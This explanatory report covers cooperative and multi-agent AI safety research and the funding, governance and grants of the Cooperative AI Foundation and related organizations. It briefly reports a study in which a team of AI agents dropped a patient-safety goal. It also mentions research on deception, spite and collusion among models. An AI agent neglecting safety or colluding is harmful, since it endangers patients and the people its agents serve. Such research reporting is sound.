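# Organizations founded after 2020 for multi-agent and cooperative AI safety, and how they fared

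## What problem were these organizations set up to work on?

Multi-agent safety is research on the harm that can arise when several AI systems interact, including systems that are each safe alone. It differs from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its principal (the person or organization it acts for) wants. Until 2020, most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with one system serving one principal. Around that year, several researchers argued that solving this case would still leave considerable danger.

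Two new organizations, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity that funds research) and Encultured AI (a start-up), took up the problem. Three older institutions already had people working on related questions: the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity now based in London; the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley; and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

### One principal or several

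Two self-driving cars that meet where two lanes merge can each obey their own passenger perfectly and still block each other or collide, because obedience does not settle who goes first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the relation between passenger and car a "vertical" coordination problem. One party's wishes have priority, and once alignment succeeds the two want the same thing. The relation between the two passengers is "horizontal" because the wishes of both count and neither may simply overrule the other.

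Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify cases by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems. One person relying on one AI system is "single/single" delegation, and one company running a team of agents is "single/multi". A committee overseeing one system is "multi/single", and the two cars with their two passengers are "multi/multi". An institution counts as a single human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

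Problems can arise even when all the agents serve one principal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a lone language-model agent (a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions) with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one manager and eight coders. Both were told to build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Catching 95 percent of the cases among the test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so no classifier could meet both goals and the agents had to choose between them.

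With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's classifiers caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's classifiers did. The coders kept to their own modules, and often no one took responsibility for whether the finished system missed sick patients. The gap was far smaller with two weaker models, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested. Tests of a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how its team will behave. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

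That solution works only if one principal owns the whole team and can put somebody in charge. When the agents answer to different principals, nobody has that authority. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and three other funders, describes most current deployments as teams under a single actor, with mixed populations of agents from different actors only beginning to appear.

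### A worked example

The standard model of the horizontal problem is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each party does best by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. Suppose two farms draw water from the same well, and each farmer has an AI agent that controls the pump. Each agent can limit its pumping or pump hard. In each pair of numbers, the first is farm A's profit for the season and the second is farm B's.

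| | B restrains | B pumps hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pumps hard** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Farmer A has asked his agent for as much profit as possible. If B's agent shows restraint, A's agent earns 5 by pumping hard and 3 by showing restraint. If B's agent pumps hard, A's agent earns 1 by pumping hard and 0 by showing restraint. Pumping hard is better either way, so a faithful agent does it. B's agent faces the same payoffs and does the same, so each farm earns 1, though each would have earned 3 if both agents had shown restraint.

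Neither agent misunderstood its farmer, lied or disobeyed. An inspector who examined either agent alone would find nothing to fix. Farmer A had no grounds to complain about the choice, because restraint would have brought in 0. Making the agents smarter or more loyal does not help.

Changing the game around the agents does help. Dafoe and colleagues point to conditional commitment. A's agent might bind itself to restrain if and only if B's does. B's agent then gets 3 by restraining and 1 by pumping hard, so it restrains. This works only if B's agent has good reason to believe the promise. An institution such as a water authority can also change the game with a fine of more than 2 for hard pumping, which makes restraint the better choice whatever the other farm does.

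Repeated interaction can also make cooperation possible. Suppose the agents meet every season with no fixed end, and each restrains itself until the other pumps hard, then pumps hard in every later season. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to next season relative to this one. Lasting restraint is worth 3 each season, or 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Pumping hard is worth 5 now and 1 in every later season, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Restraint therefore holds only if the agents are patient enough that *d* is at least 1/2.

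The example has two limitations. It assumes that each farmer cares only about his own profit, but an agent faithfully representing a more neighborly farmer would face different payoffs. It also leaves out everyone except the two players. If the players were rival shops and "restraint" meant keeping prices high, their customers would much prefer (1,1). Dafoe and colleagues discuss this problem as collusion, and any program to make AI systems better at cooperating has to address it.

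### The two agendas of 2020

Andrew Critch was at the Berkeley center and David Krueger at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, when they published ARCHES in mid-2020. ARCHES examines how technical research could lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Its central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which no group of humans could then stop. Critch and Krueger preferred this concept to superintelligence because narrower abilities, such as very fast self-replication, might be enough. They described how each of 29 research directions might help and how it might backfire. They argued throughout that once one person can delegate safely to one powerful system, others will want a share in it or will build their own. The world then moves to multi/multi delegation, in which many people delegate to many systems,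 whether or not anyone has studied it. Progress on the single system can therefore cause harm if it brings on that world too early. People might cope unaided, as they did with the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, or they might not, as in the 2010 "flash crash", when competing trading algorithms sent the stock market plunging. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which. They asked researchers to work out the multi/multi problems in technical detail before anyone needed the answers, though only four of their 29 directions fall under that heading.

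*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a December 2020 paper by Dafoe and seven colleagues, called for a new field of research on making AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people, and at helping people cooperate. Seven of the eight listed DeepMind as an affiliation. They objected that machine learning had become famous for games such as chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. They counted citations and found that 10 to 15 percent of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, against 2 percent in economics papers. (Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions.) They asked for work on four capabilities, namely understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments,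 and building institutions. They also asked for training environments in which cooperation is hard, learnable and measurable, especially ones where interests partly conflict. They acknowledged that these capabilities could be dangerous, since an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. But they hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They conceded that this argument is weaker for abilities that destroy things than for those that merely transfer wealth.

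The two texts overlap a good deal, but ARCHES starts from extinction and works back to research topics, while *Open Problems* starts from cooperation as a scientific subject and hardly relies on the risk of catastrophe to justify the research. The Center on Long-Term Risk had its own 2020 agenda on conflict between AI systems. Allan Dafoe and Critch brought the ideas to the new organizations, Dafoe as chair of the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees until May 2025 and Critch as a co-founder of Encultured AI.

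### The organizations and their dates

| Organization | Began | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Announced May 2021, registered as a charity December 2022 | Founded after 2020 |
| Encultured AI | Founded 2021, announced 2022 | Founded after 2020 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | July 2013 | Older institution |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | Older institution |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Older institution |

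A commentary in the journal *Nature* introduced the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had a $15 million commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk is the one organization that is hard to classify. By legal form alone it would count as new, because its operations moved to an independent British charity only at the end of 2021. But its *Transparency* page traces the work back to 2013, when volunteers did all of it, and until the move it ran as a project of a Swiss charity. The Berkeley center opened with a different focus. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported that it had a grant of $5,555,550 and would focus on value alignment, meaning methods by which AI systems learn what a human wants.

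### Measures of success

Five measures help judge how these organizations fared, though each can mislead: income and spending, staff, published output, other people's use of that output, and continuity of purpose.

Money is the easiest measure to check, at least for charities that file accounts, but it reflects effort rather than results, and a single year can mislead. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* records income of £2.42 million and spending of about £92,000 in 2022. The next year, the foundation spent more than it took in. Total budgets are nearly useless for DeepMind and the Berkeley center, where multi-agent research is one activity among many.

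Staff numbers are a similarly weak measure. A funder with a small office may support far more researchers than it employs, and the foundation also relies on unpaid senior researchers to review grant applications. A researcher at a large laboratory who co-authors one paper on cooperation may spend the rest of the year on something else.

Published output is closer to what the organizations exist to produce, but credit is hard to assign. ARCHES has one author from Berkeley and one from Montreal, and *Open Problems* came out before the Cooperative AI Foundation existed. A count of papers also does not show what would have happened without the money. The foundation considers this when it weighs a research area, asking, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" Nobody can observe the answer directly. The closest approximation would probably come from following the later work of rejected applicants,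 but even that comparison is rough because funders try to pick the stronger proposals.

Use by others is better evidence than output alone, provided the use is real. The foundation's 2026 call for proposals lists both 2020 texts among 13 earlier works that it builds on, going back to 1986. This shows that the funders knew the texts, but not that the texts changed what anyone did, and the foundation is not independent of *Open Problems*. A research group building on a tool, or a regulator rewriting a rule, would be stronger evidence.

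Real use also takes time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) says that most of the intended impacts "will take years to realise", and that the trustees mainly assess whether activities went well in the short term. Tilli (2025) says much the same on the foundation's behalf in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. In the meantime, the foundation relies on surveys. After the 2024 summer school, 74 percent of attendees said that it had made them keener on a career in cooperative AI. But these people had chosen to attend, and they may not go on to work in the field.

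Continuity of purpose means that an organization still works on the problem it started with. Official statements of purpose are too broad to establish this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's registered purposes, for example, begin with advancing education about "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence", which would cover almost any change of direction. The evidence has to come from an organization's work. Continuity is not always good, since an organization may change course after learning that its first plan was a bad one. The measure fits DeepMind and the Berkeley center least well because neither began as a multi-agent safety organization. For them, one can only track whether particular people and projects continued.

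## How was the Cooperative AI Foundation funded, staffed and governed?

Almost all of the Cooperative AI Foundation's money has come from one Swiss donor, first called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, then Polaris Ventures, and now Macroscopic Ventures. The donor pledged the foundation's initial $15 million in May 2021, and the president of the donor's board also sat on the foundation's board for the next four years. The foundation was never short of money, and it spent only 62 percent of its income between July 2022 and December 2024, the period covered by its published accounts. By 2026 its trustees were worried instead about whether the plans of 2021 still suited the AI systems that had appeared since.

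### One donor, three names

Swiss commercial register records link the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Polaris Ventures and Macroscopic Ventures. According to Moneyhouse, a service that republishes the register, the Center was registered as an association based in Basel in September 2019 and changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022. OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) lists Macroscopic under the same registration number. The association's official purpose is to improve the quality of life of future generations, mainly by supporting research on how to avoid risks from technology. Its listed topics include artificial intelligence, game theory and the study of conflict.

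Much of the charity's early wealth came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The president of its board, Ruairi Donnelly, was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff in 2019. *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, explains how the money reached the charity. FTX let early employees buy its token for 5 cents, weeks before the public could buy it at $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary as about 11.2 million tokens and had FTX send them to the charity, which he had co-founded. The charity sold tokens once public trading began. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*, which also draws on the *Journal*, puts the charity's gain at $150 million. About $30 million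 of that was in an FTX account when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and the charity could not withdraw it.

Donnelly's lawyer told the newspaper that his client had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. The lawyer also said that the tokens were unpaid wages and had never been FTX's funds, according to *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from his firm, Mintz. Whether the tokens belonged to FTX matters to anyone who depends on the donor, because the creditors of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover money it gave away.

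The donor's wealth has varied widely. A page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, puts its equity at around $45 million in late 2020 and $350 million in late May 2021, most of it in assets that were hard to sell. The $15 million pledge equaled a third of the donor's equity half a year earlier and about 4 percent of its equity a few weeks later. By July 2022 its equity was about $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* estimates the donor's 2025 grants at around $30 million. The donor's own Idealist profile, *Macroscopic Ventures*, describes a team of 14 that makes up to $100 million a year in grants and investments.

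### How the $15 million relates to the four-year commitment

The foundation's accounts give a different figure from the one in the announcement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* describes that year's money as one installment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. A year later, the foundation reported an installment of $3.0 million within a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. These are almost certainly the same commitment in two currencies. The two totals imply a rate of $1.27 to the pound, as does the 2024 installment, which the accounts record as £2.36 million.

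Neither report specifies which four years the commitment covered, and the numbers fit 2022 to 2025 and 2023 to 2026 about equally well. If it began in 2022, the £2.42 million recorded for that year was the first installment, and about £2.2 million remained for 2025. If it began in 2023, about £4.6 million remained for 2025 and 2026, or £2.3 million a year. In both cases, the remaining yearly amounts are similar to the earlier installments.

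The second reading, in which the four-year commitment of $11.4 million was the remainder of the original $15 million pledge and expires at the end of 2026, fits the sums better. The £2.42 million was worth about $2.9 million at the exchange rate of late 2022, which brings the total to $14.3 million, and small payments before July 2022 could account for the rest. This is only an inference from the sums, though. On the first reading, the donor's firm commitment ran out at the end of 2025, and about $3.6 million of the pledge lies outside it.

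### What the accounts show

The column usually labeled "2022" covers only the six months from July to December.

| | July–Dec 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42m | £1.97m | £2.37m |
| Spending | £0.09m | £2.35m | £1.73m |
| Grants (part of spending) | £0.01m | £1.81m | £1.03m |
| Staff costs (part of spending) | £0.04m | £0.17m | £0.38m |
| Reserves at year end | £2.46m | £2.08m | £2.72m |
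| Cash at year end | £0.20m | £3.61m | £3.96m |
| Average number of staff | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The foundation has filed accounts for 2025, according to a company listing (*COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*), but the Charity Commission has published figures only up to 2024.

The foundation's income over the two and a half years was £6.76 million, and it spent £4.17 million. Grants made up £2.85 million of the spending, or 68 percent. Their share fell from 77 percent in 2023 to 59 percent in 2024, when grants dropped by 43 percent, staff costs more than doubled, and spending on events rose from about £148,000 to £250,000. The foundation was changing from a small grantmaker into an organization that also ran programs and did its own research.

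In these figures, the foundation counts a grant as spent in the year it makes the offer, even if it pays the money much later. The exception is an offer that depends on conditions the recipient has yet to meet. At the end of 2023 the foundation had £3.61 million in cash but only £2.08 million in reserves, and most of the gap was probably grants it had promised but not yet paid.

The foundation started slowly because most of its money had not yet arrived. At the end of 2022 it was still waiting for £2.26 million of the £2.42 million it had recorded as income, so it had about £200,000 in the bank. Its founders had set up the company in June 2021, but it became a registered charity only on 12 December 2022, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*. That was 19 months after the announcement in *Nature*. The donor may well have waited for registration before paying the large sums,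 since they arrived soon afterwards. Even with the money, three employees with no regular grant process could hardly have spent £2.4 million sensibly in six months.

The delay held up the field less than the accounts suggest, because the donor also paid researchers directly. In its *Announcements*, the Cooperative AI Foundation reported its first major grant, $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and said the donor would give the laboratory another $3 million.

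In 2023 the foundation promised £1.81 million in grants, well above its target of 1.18 million. (The trustees' report prints both "USD" and a pound sign before the target, but the foundation beat it in either currency.) For 2024 the trustees expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research, if enough good proposals came in. Grants that year came to £1.03 million, more than a quarter of it for doctoral fellowships, and reserves grew by £636,000. The foundation had the money to give more, but either did not find enough work it wanted to fund or could not assess and approve it quickly enough.

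### Cautious with spending, careless with cash

The trustees described the reserves as "way in excess" of the foundation's policy, which is to hold at least three months of general operating costs. They put this minimum at £25,000 in the 2023 report and £150,000 in the 2024 report. The earlier figure was too low, since three months of spending on everything except grants came to about £133,000 in 2023. Using the 2024 figure, the reserves at the end of 2024 were 18 times the minimum.

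Some reserves make sense for a charity that promises researchers money over several years, but the way the foundation kept them is harder to defend. It held them in cash and used no interest-bearing accounts, and it received £924 in interest in 2023. British interest rates were above 4 percent throughout 2024. At 4 percent, the £3.6 million the foundation had at the start of that year would have earned about £144,000, more than a third of its staff bill. An ordinary savings account would have earned interest without the risky investments that trustees of a young charity have reason to avoid.

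Exchange rates have had a smaller effect on the foundation's finances. The donor pledged dollars, while the foundation keeps its books and pays most of its staff costs in pounds. Exchange-rate movements cost it about £76,000 in 2023 and gained it £39,000 in 2024. That swing of about £115,000 is the main reason its support costs appear to have fallen from £179,000 to £20,000. The other main reason is a £49,000 drop in legal and professional fees.

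### From joint leadership to a chief executive

For its first five years the foundation had no permanent chief executive. Lewis Hammond, a technical AI safety researcher, joined in January 2022 and served for a time as acting executive director, according to The Org's *Lewis Hammond*. A chief operating officer worked alongside him until leaving in May 2023. The trustees then made Hammond research director and hired David Norman as managing director, starting in November 2023. The two led the foundation jointly, setting priorities and budgets with the trustees and sharing responsibility for finances and outside partnerships.

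The arrangement suited a grantmaker that needed both scientific judgment and working systems, and it lasted as the Cooperative AI Foundation grew. The foundation had an average of six employees in 2024, and by late 2025 its website listed 11 people, including three research analysts. At least five of the 11 had jobs mainly in research or grants. The staff all work remotely, from Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and France.

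In spring 2026 the trustees advertised for a single leader. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) says that AI had advanced quickly and that advanced agents would enter society much sooner than the founders had expected. The foundation might therefore have to change its activities and research priorities, and even "our foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means may need ...". Its mission page had been written with slower progress in mind. The page defines advanced AI partly as the systems expected in the next 10 to 20 years and gives priority to improvements on that timescale.

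The trustees asked candidates for the foundation's leadership to present a vision for it at interview, rather than settling on a new direction first and hiring someone to carry it out. The salary was between £90,000 and £140,000. This approach gave the new leader a say in the direction, but it left a charity with ample money and a growing staff openly unsettled about its direction for much of 2026. That is awkward for an organization whose purpose includes telling a young field which problems matter most, though pretending that nothing had changed since 2021 would have been worse.

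Brigit Goebelbecker became the foundation's first chief executive in October 2026. According to *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026), she came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, where she had worked on strategy for two years as the staff grew from dozens to hundreds. Before that, she had worked on road safety in East Africa, helped launch a cybersecurity program of more than $100 million for New York City, and co-founded a non-profit that helps people enter careers in the social sector. She has degrees in cultural studies, economic development, public policy and business.

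The notice asked for a well-developed understanding of cooperative AI's technical concepts and experience leading teams. The trustees evidently gave great weight to building an organization, and Hammond remains research director to provide technical expertise. Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the trustees, said this was "the moment for CAIF to accelerate and scale its efforts". Goebelbecker had been in the post for about two months by December 2026, too short to judge what she will change.

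### Who sits on the board

The Cooperative AI Foundation announced five prospective trustees in 2021, and the same five still made up the board at the end of 2024. They had planned to recruit new members that year, but the search continued into 2025, and the board then changed quickly.

| Trustee | Position elsewhere | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | From 2021; chair until May 2025 |
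| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins University | From 2021; chair since May 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | From 2021; off the register by May 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 2021 to March 2025 |
| Ruairi Donnelly | President of the donor's board | 2021 to June 2025 |
| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's cyber ambassador | From May 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Macroscopic Ventures | From June 2025 |
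| Thore Graepel | Google DeepMind | From October 2025 |

The founding board included Amodei, who ran one of the leading AI companies, and Horvitz, Microsoft's most senior scientist. It is hard to tell whether the foundation gained much from having them on the board, and people in such jobs have little time for a charity with six employees. The foundation's accounts and announcements give no reason for Amodei's resignation. The date of Horvitz's exit is less clear, because he appears beside Graepel on the foundation's late-2025 website but OpenCharities no longer lists him.

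The newer trustees have backgrounds closer to cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* notes that Graepel co-wrote two papers that launched cooperative AI as a field and contributed to AlphaGo, the system that mastered Go. Tang has experience of human cooperation on a national scale. The foundation's *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* describes her part in building Join, a Taiwanese government website where citizens' proposals led to better tax software and changes to cancer treatment rules. Clifton, formerly of the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. He joined the day Donnelly resigned, so the donor has had someone on the board without a break.

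The trustees now have more control over grants. A committee that includes outside advisors reviews applications and makes recommendations. Under the rules in the 2023 report, the two executives could then approve any grant below £200,000, and larger ones went to the trustees. In the 2024 report, the limit is £50,000. Of the nine recipients in 2023, three got more than £200,000 but eight got more than £50,000, so under the new rule the trustees decide on nearly every substantial research grant. This adds a check on a small staff and gives the board, including its member from the donor, a say in many more decisions.

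### Weighing the dependence

In 2023 and 2024 the foundation received about £30,000, or 0.7 percent of its income, from sources other than its main donor, mostly as contributions to the cost of events. This dependence could have hurt the foundation when FTX collapsed, a month before the foundation became a registered charity, because the donor had some $30 million held at FTX. The donor still paid its installments, which came to around £2 million a year. It placed no restrictions on their use, so the trustees could move money between grants, events and staff as they learned what worked. A foundation funded by smaller project grants would have had less freedom, and its staff would have spent more time on applications.

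The stability came with weaker independence. Until June 2025 Donnelly presided over Polaris Ventures, which funded the foundation, while also serving as one of the foundation's trustees. Both years' accounts report no transactions with related parties. That may be correct, since the rules depend on how much control a person has over the other body, and Donnelly was one of four members of the donor's board. The link was also public in the Swiss register. But the accounts list Donnelly as a trustee and Polaris Ventures under income without disclosing the connection, though a sentence would have been enough to do so.

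The EA Forum lists Anthropic's first two major funding rounds among Macroscopic's past investments, so for a time the donor also had money in a company whose head was a trustee of the foundation. No evidence suggests that this influenced any grant, but it shows how few people were involved. Vincent Conitzer, who led the laboratory that received the first major grant, is also listed among the foundation's advisors. The field is so small that barring experts from assessing proposals by people they know would leave almost no reviewers, so publishing the connections is probably the best remedy.

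A more serious problem is that Macroscopic supports several of the field's main institutions. Its past grants include money for the foundation, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. If Macroscopic lost interest in cooperation between AI systems, or lost much of its wealth, all of them would suffer at once and could not easily help one another. Its register entries show that it has added animal protection to its official purpose since 2023, and its own profile now lists AI welfare and animal welfare beside cooperative AI. The foundation's $3.0 million for 2024 equals about a tenth of what Macroscopic gave away in 2025, so Macroscopic could easily keep funding the foundation but could also stop without much effect on its own work.

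The trustees seem to have recognized the risk. Their 2026 notice gives the chief executive the task of "building a diversified funding base". The first sign of a broader base came in June 2026, when the foundation launched a joint call for research worth up to $10 million (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). The partners are a philanthropic science funder, an AI laboratory and a British government agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. The announcement does not list each partner's contribution. Because the money is for outside researchers, the call broadens funding for the field more clearly than it broadens the foundation's own. It also creates a new tie between the board and a funder, because Dafoe and Graepel both work at Google DeepMind. Including Clifton, three of the five current trustees work for organizations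 that fund the foundation or its joint programs.

If Macroscopic had stopped funding the foundation at the end of 2024, the foundation's reserves would have covered about 19 months of spending at that year's rate. If it had also stopped making new grants, the reserves would have covered staff, events and other costs for almost four years. The staff has nearly doubled since, so reserves of the same size would now run out sooner.

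## What did the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants and programs produce?

The foundation helped fund the start of two university laboratories, paid for about 20 other research projects, and has taught roughly 200 people at its summer schools. In February 2025 it published a report on multi-agent risks, and within 18 months real incidents had matched several of the patterns the report described. There is much less evidence that AI companies or governments acted on the foundation's work.

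### Who received the grants

By July 2025 the foundation had published details of 17 grants, worth roughly £2.9 million in total. It described the first 12 in 2024 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024) and the other five in 2025, when it also announced that it had made four more grants (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

| Recipient | Amount | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–25 | New laboratory on the game theory of AI cooperation |
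| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–23 | New laboratory on learning among several agents |
| Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | 2023–24 | Melting Pot contest |
| Khan, University College London | £10,000 | 2023 | Steering how other agents learn |
| Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–25 | Defining individual and shared intentions |
| Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–25 | Unplanned cooperation in large groups |
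| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | 2024 | Commitments by a leader that make others cooperate |
| Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–25 | Aligning an AI system with many people at once |
| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–25 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Jaques and Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | Negotiation and deception in language models |
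| Chakraborty and Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | Measuring how cooperative agents are |
| Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | 2024–26 | Norms among self-interested agents |
| Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | 2024–25 | Adapting quickly to new teammates |
| Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–26 | How models acquire goals such as spite |
| Hatz, Uppsala | SEK 639,830 | 2025–26 | Measuring the capacity to coerce |
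| Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | 2024–27 | Support for humanitarian negotiators |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | SEK 373,000 | 2025 | Interacting agents and international security |

Eleven of the 17 grants went to American universities, which received more than four-fifths of the money. The earliest grants paid for laboratories and for work on game theory and reinforcement learning. From 2023, grants also funded projects on language models, and the newest ones extend to peace research and diplomacy.

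In 2023 the foundation committed £1.81 million, mostly to established researchers at well-known universities. At the end of that year it replaced its grant process with an open call, and the results were very different.

### Three grants from 350 applications

The new call had four deadlines between January and October 2024. According to its accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation received just over 350 applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total, an acceptance rate of about 0.9 percent. It also asked for revisions to two more proposals, worth about £170,000 together. Counting both as successes would raise the rate to about 1.4 percent.

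In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, Cecilia Tilli, who ran the grants at the time, reported that the three awards used less than half of the year's grant budget. A large majority of the proposals were outside the foundation's subject. If a quarter were on the subject, which is probably a high estimate, the foundation accepted about 3.4 percent of those. It funded none without conditions or revisions.

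The competition was a burden for everyone involved. Each applicant had to write a full proposal, and if that took just one week, applicants together spent almost seven years of work for three winners. The foundation had to hire contractors because its own technical staff could not handle the volume, while senior outside researchers mostly reviewed for free. Reviewers also wrote detailed comments for many rejected applicants, but these often backfired. Applicants with hopeless proposals took any comment as encouragement and applied again, while several with promising ideas never came back.

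The foundation blamed its own communication, saying it had kept the scope as broad as possible and applicants could not tell what it wanted. This explains the off-topic proposals but not the weaknesses of the rest. Either few researchers in 2024 knew the field well enough to write a strong proposal, or the foundation's standard was very high. The foundation had easily committed £1.81 million to established researchers a year earlier, which suggests the first explanation, though stricter review may also have played a part.

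For 2025 the foundation asked for a two-page outline first and invited only the best applicants to write a full proposal. Reviewers commented early enough for applicants to improve their proposals. Applicants had to choose from a list of research areas. Staff took over the final recommendations from outside advisors, who had been too busy to take part consistently. The two priority areas were measuring agents' abilities that affect cooperation and measuring how agents tend to behave. For example, an agent may be able to negotiate a fair deal but tend to push for an unfair one.

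The Cooperative AI Foundation kept its original focus through these changes. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), it told applicants that the most important failures occur when agents have different objectives. It gave low priority to work on teams of agents that share a goal and generally ruled out work on aligning one agent with one person.

The new rules also included an early-career track, which offered up to £100,000 for a one-person project lasting up to a year. The first recipient, Sophia Hatz, was already an associate professor.

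The foundation decided to screen proposals faster and tolerate more mistaken rejections, even though it had too few proposals worth funding. It expected this to save about 40 percent of the effort in the early stages and to lose very few good proposals. Reviewers could spend the saved time improving the strongest ones. This was probably a good trade, since no proposal had succeeded without improvement. The foundation also claimed that reviewers easily recognize an exceptional proposal, which is harder to accept because a funder seldom learns that a proposal it rejected was exceptional.

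By late July 2025, the foundation had apparently made at least seven grants that year, up from three in the whole 2024 call. The three 2025 grants whose amounts it had published were small, between about £30,000 and £75,000 each.

### What the finished grants left behind

The Oxford grant paid for Christian Schroeder de Witt, the first postdoctoral researcher in Jakob Foerster's new laboratory, which studies agents that must account for how other agents learn. The clearest result of the grant is Schroeder de Witt's career. By January 2025 he was supervising two of the doctoral students named in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025), and he taught multi-agent security at that year's summer school.

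Akbir Khan's £10,000 project in London studied opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on what the other side learns. In the example of the two farms that share a well, A's agent might restrain its pumping only in seasons after B's agent has done so. If B's agent learns from experience, it will learn that its own restraint leads A's agent to hold back too. Khan tested existing methods against new kinds of learners and extended them to more complex games. Related work produced a version of the Melting Pot test scenarios that needs much less computing power, so more researchers can run them. Outsiders could use that version more easily than anything else from the early grants, but the foundation calls it "related but independent work", which limits the credit the foundation can claim.

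Wolfram Barfuss, in Bonn, studied large public good games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. He wanted to know when learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to. By December 2024, the project's paper, *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, was forthcoming in the journal *PNAS*.

Ariel Procaccia's project at Harvard studied what Critch and Krueger call multi/single delegation, where several people rely on one AI system. The system infers what each person wants from their behavior and must then combine the results. The obvious method, adding up everyone's satisfaction, gives a result that depends on how the system scales each person's preferences. Suppose policy X gives Ann a satisfaction score of 9 and Ben a score of 1, while policy Y gives each of them 4. X wins, 10 to 8. If the system multiplied Ben's scores by ten, Y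 would win, 44 to 19, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Procaccia studied two ways around this. One is voting, which uses only each person's ranking of the options. The other, called Nash welfare, multiplies each option's scores together. Y wins on both scales, by 16 to 9 and by 160 to 90, because rescaling one person's scores multiplies every option's product by the same factor. The project was also meant to establish whether a computer can do these calculations in reasonable time and whether people find the resulting behavior acceptable.

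All four projects produced methods and ideas for other researchers, and none offered something that an AI company could adopt directly.

### Summer schools and fellowships

The summer school had about 50 participants in 2023, 46 in 2024, more than 65 in 2025 and 45 in 2026, so it has not grown overall. It lasts four or five days and has been held in California, England and Canada. Most 2024 participants had just started a doctorate or hoped to start one soon.

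Participants at the 2025 summer school voted on each other's statements about the field. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), they broadly agreed that AI systems should be "cautiously cooperative" rather than too trusting, but disagreed about whether the systems need explicit rules on when to cooperate.

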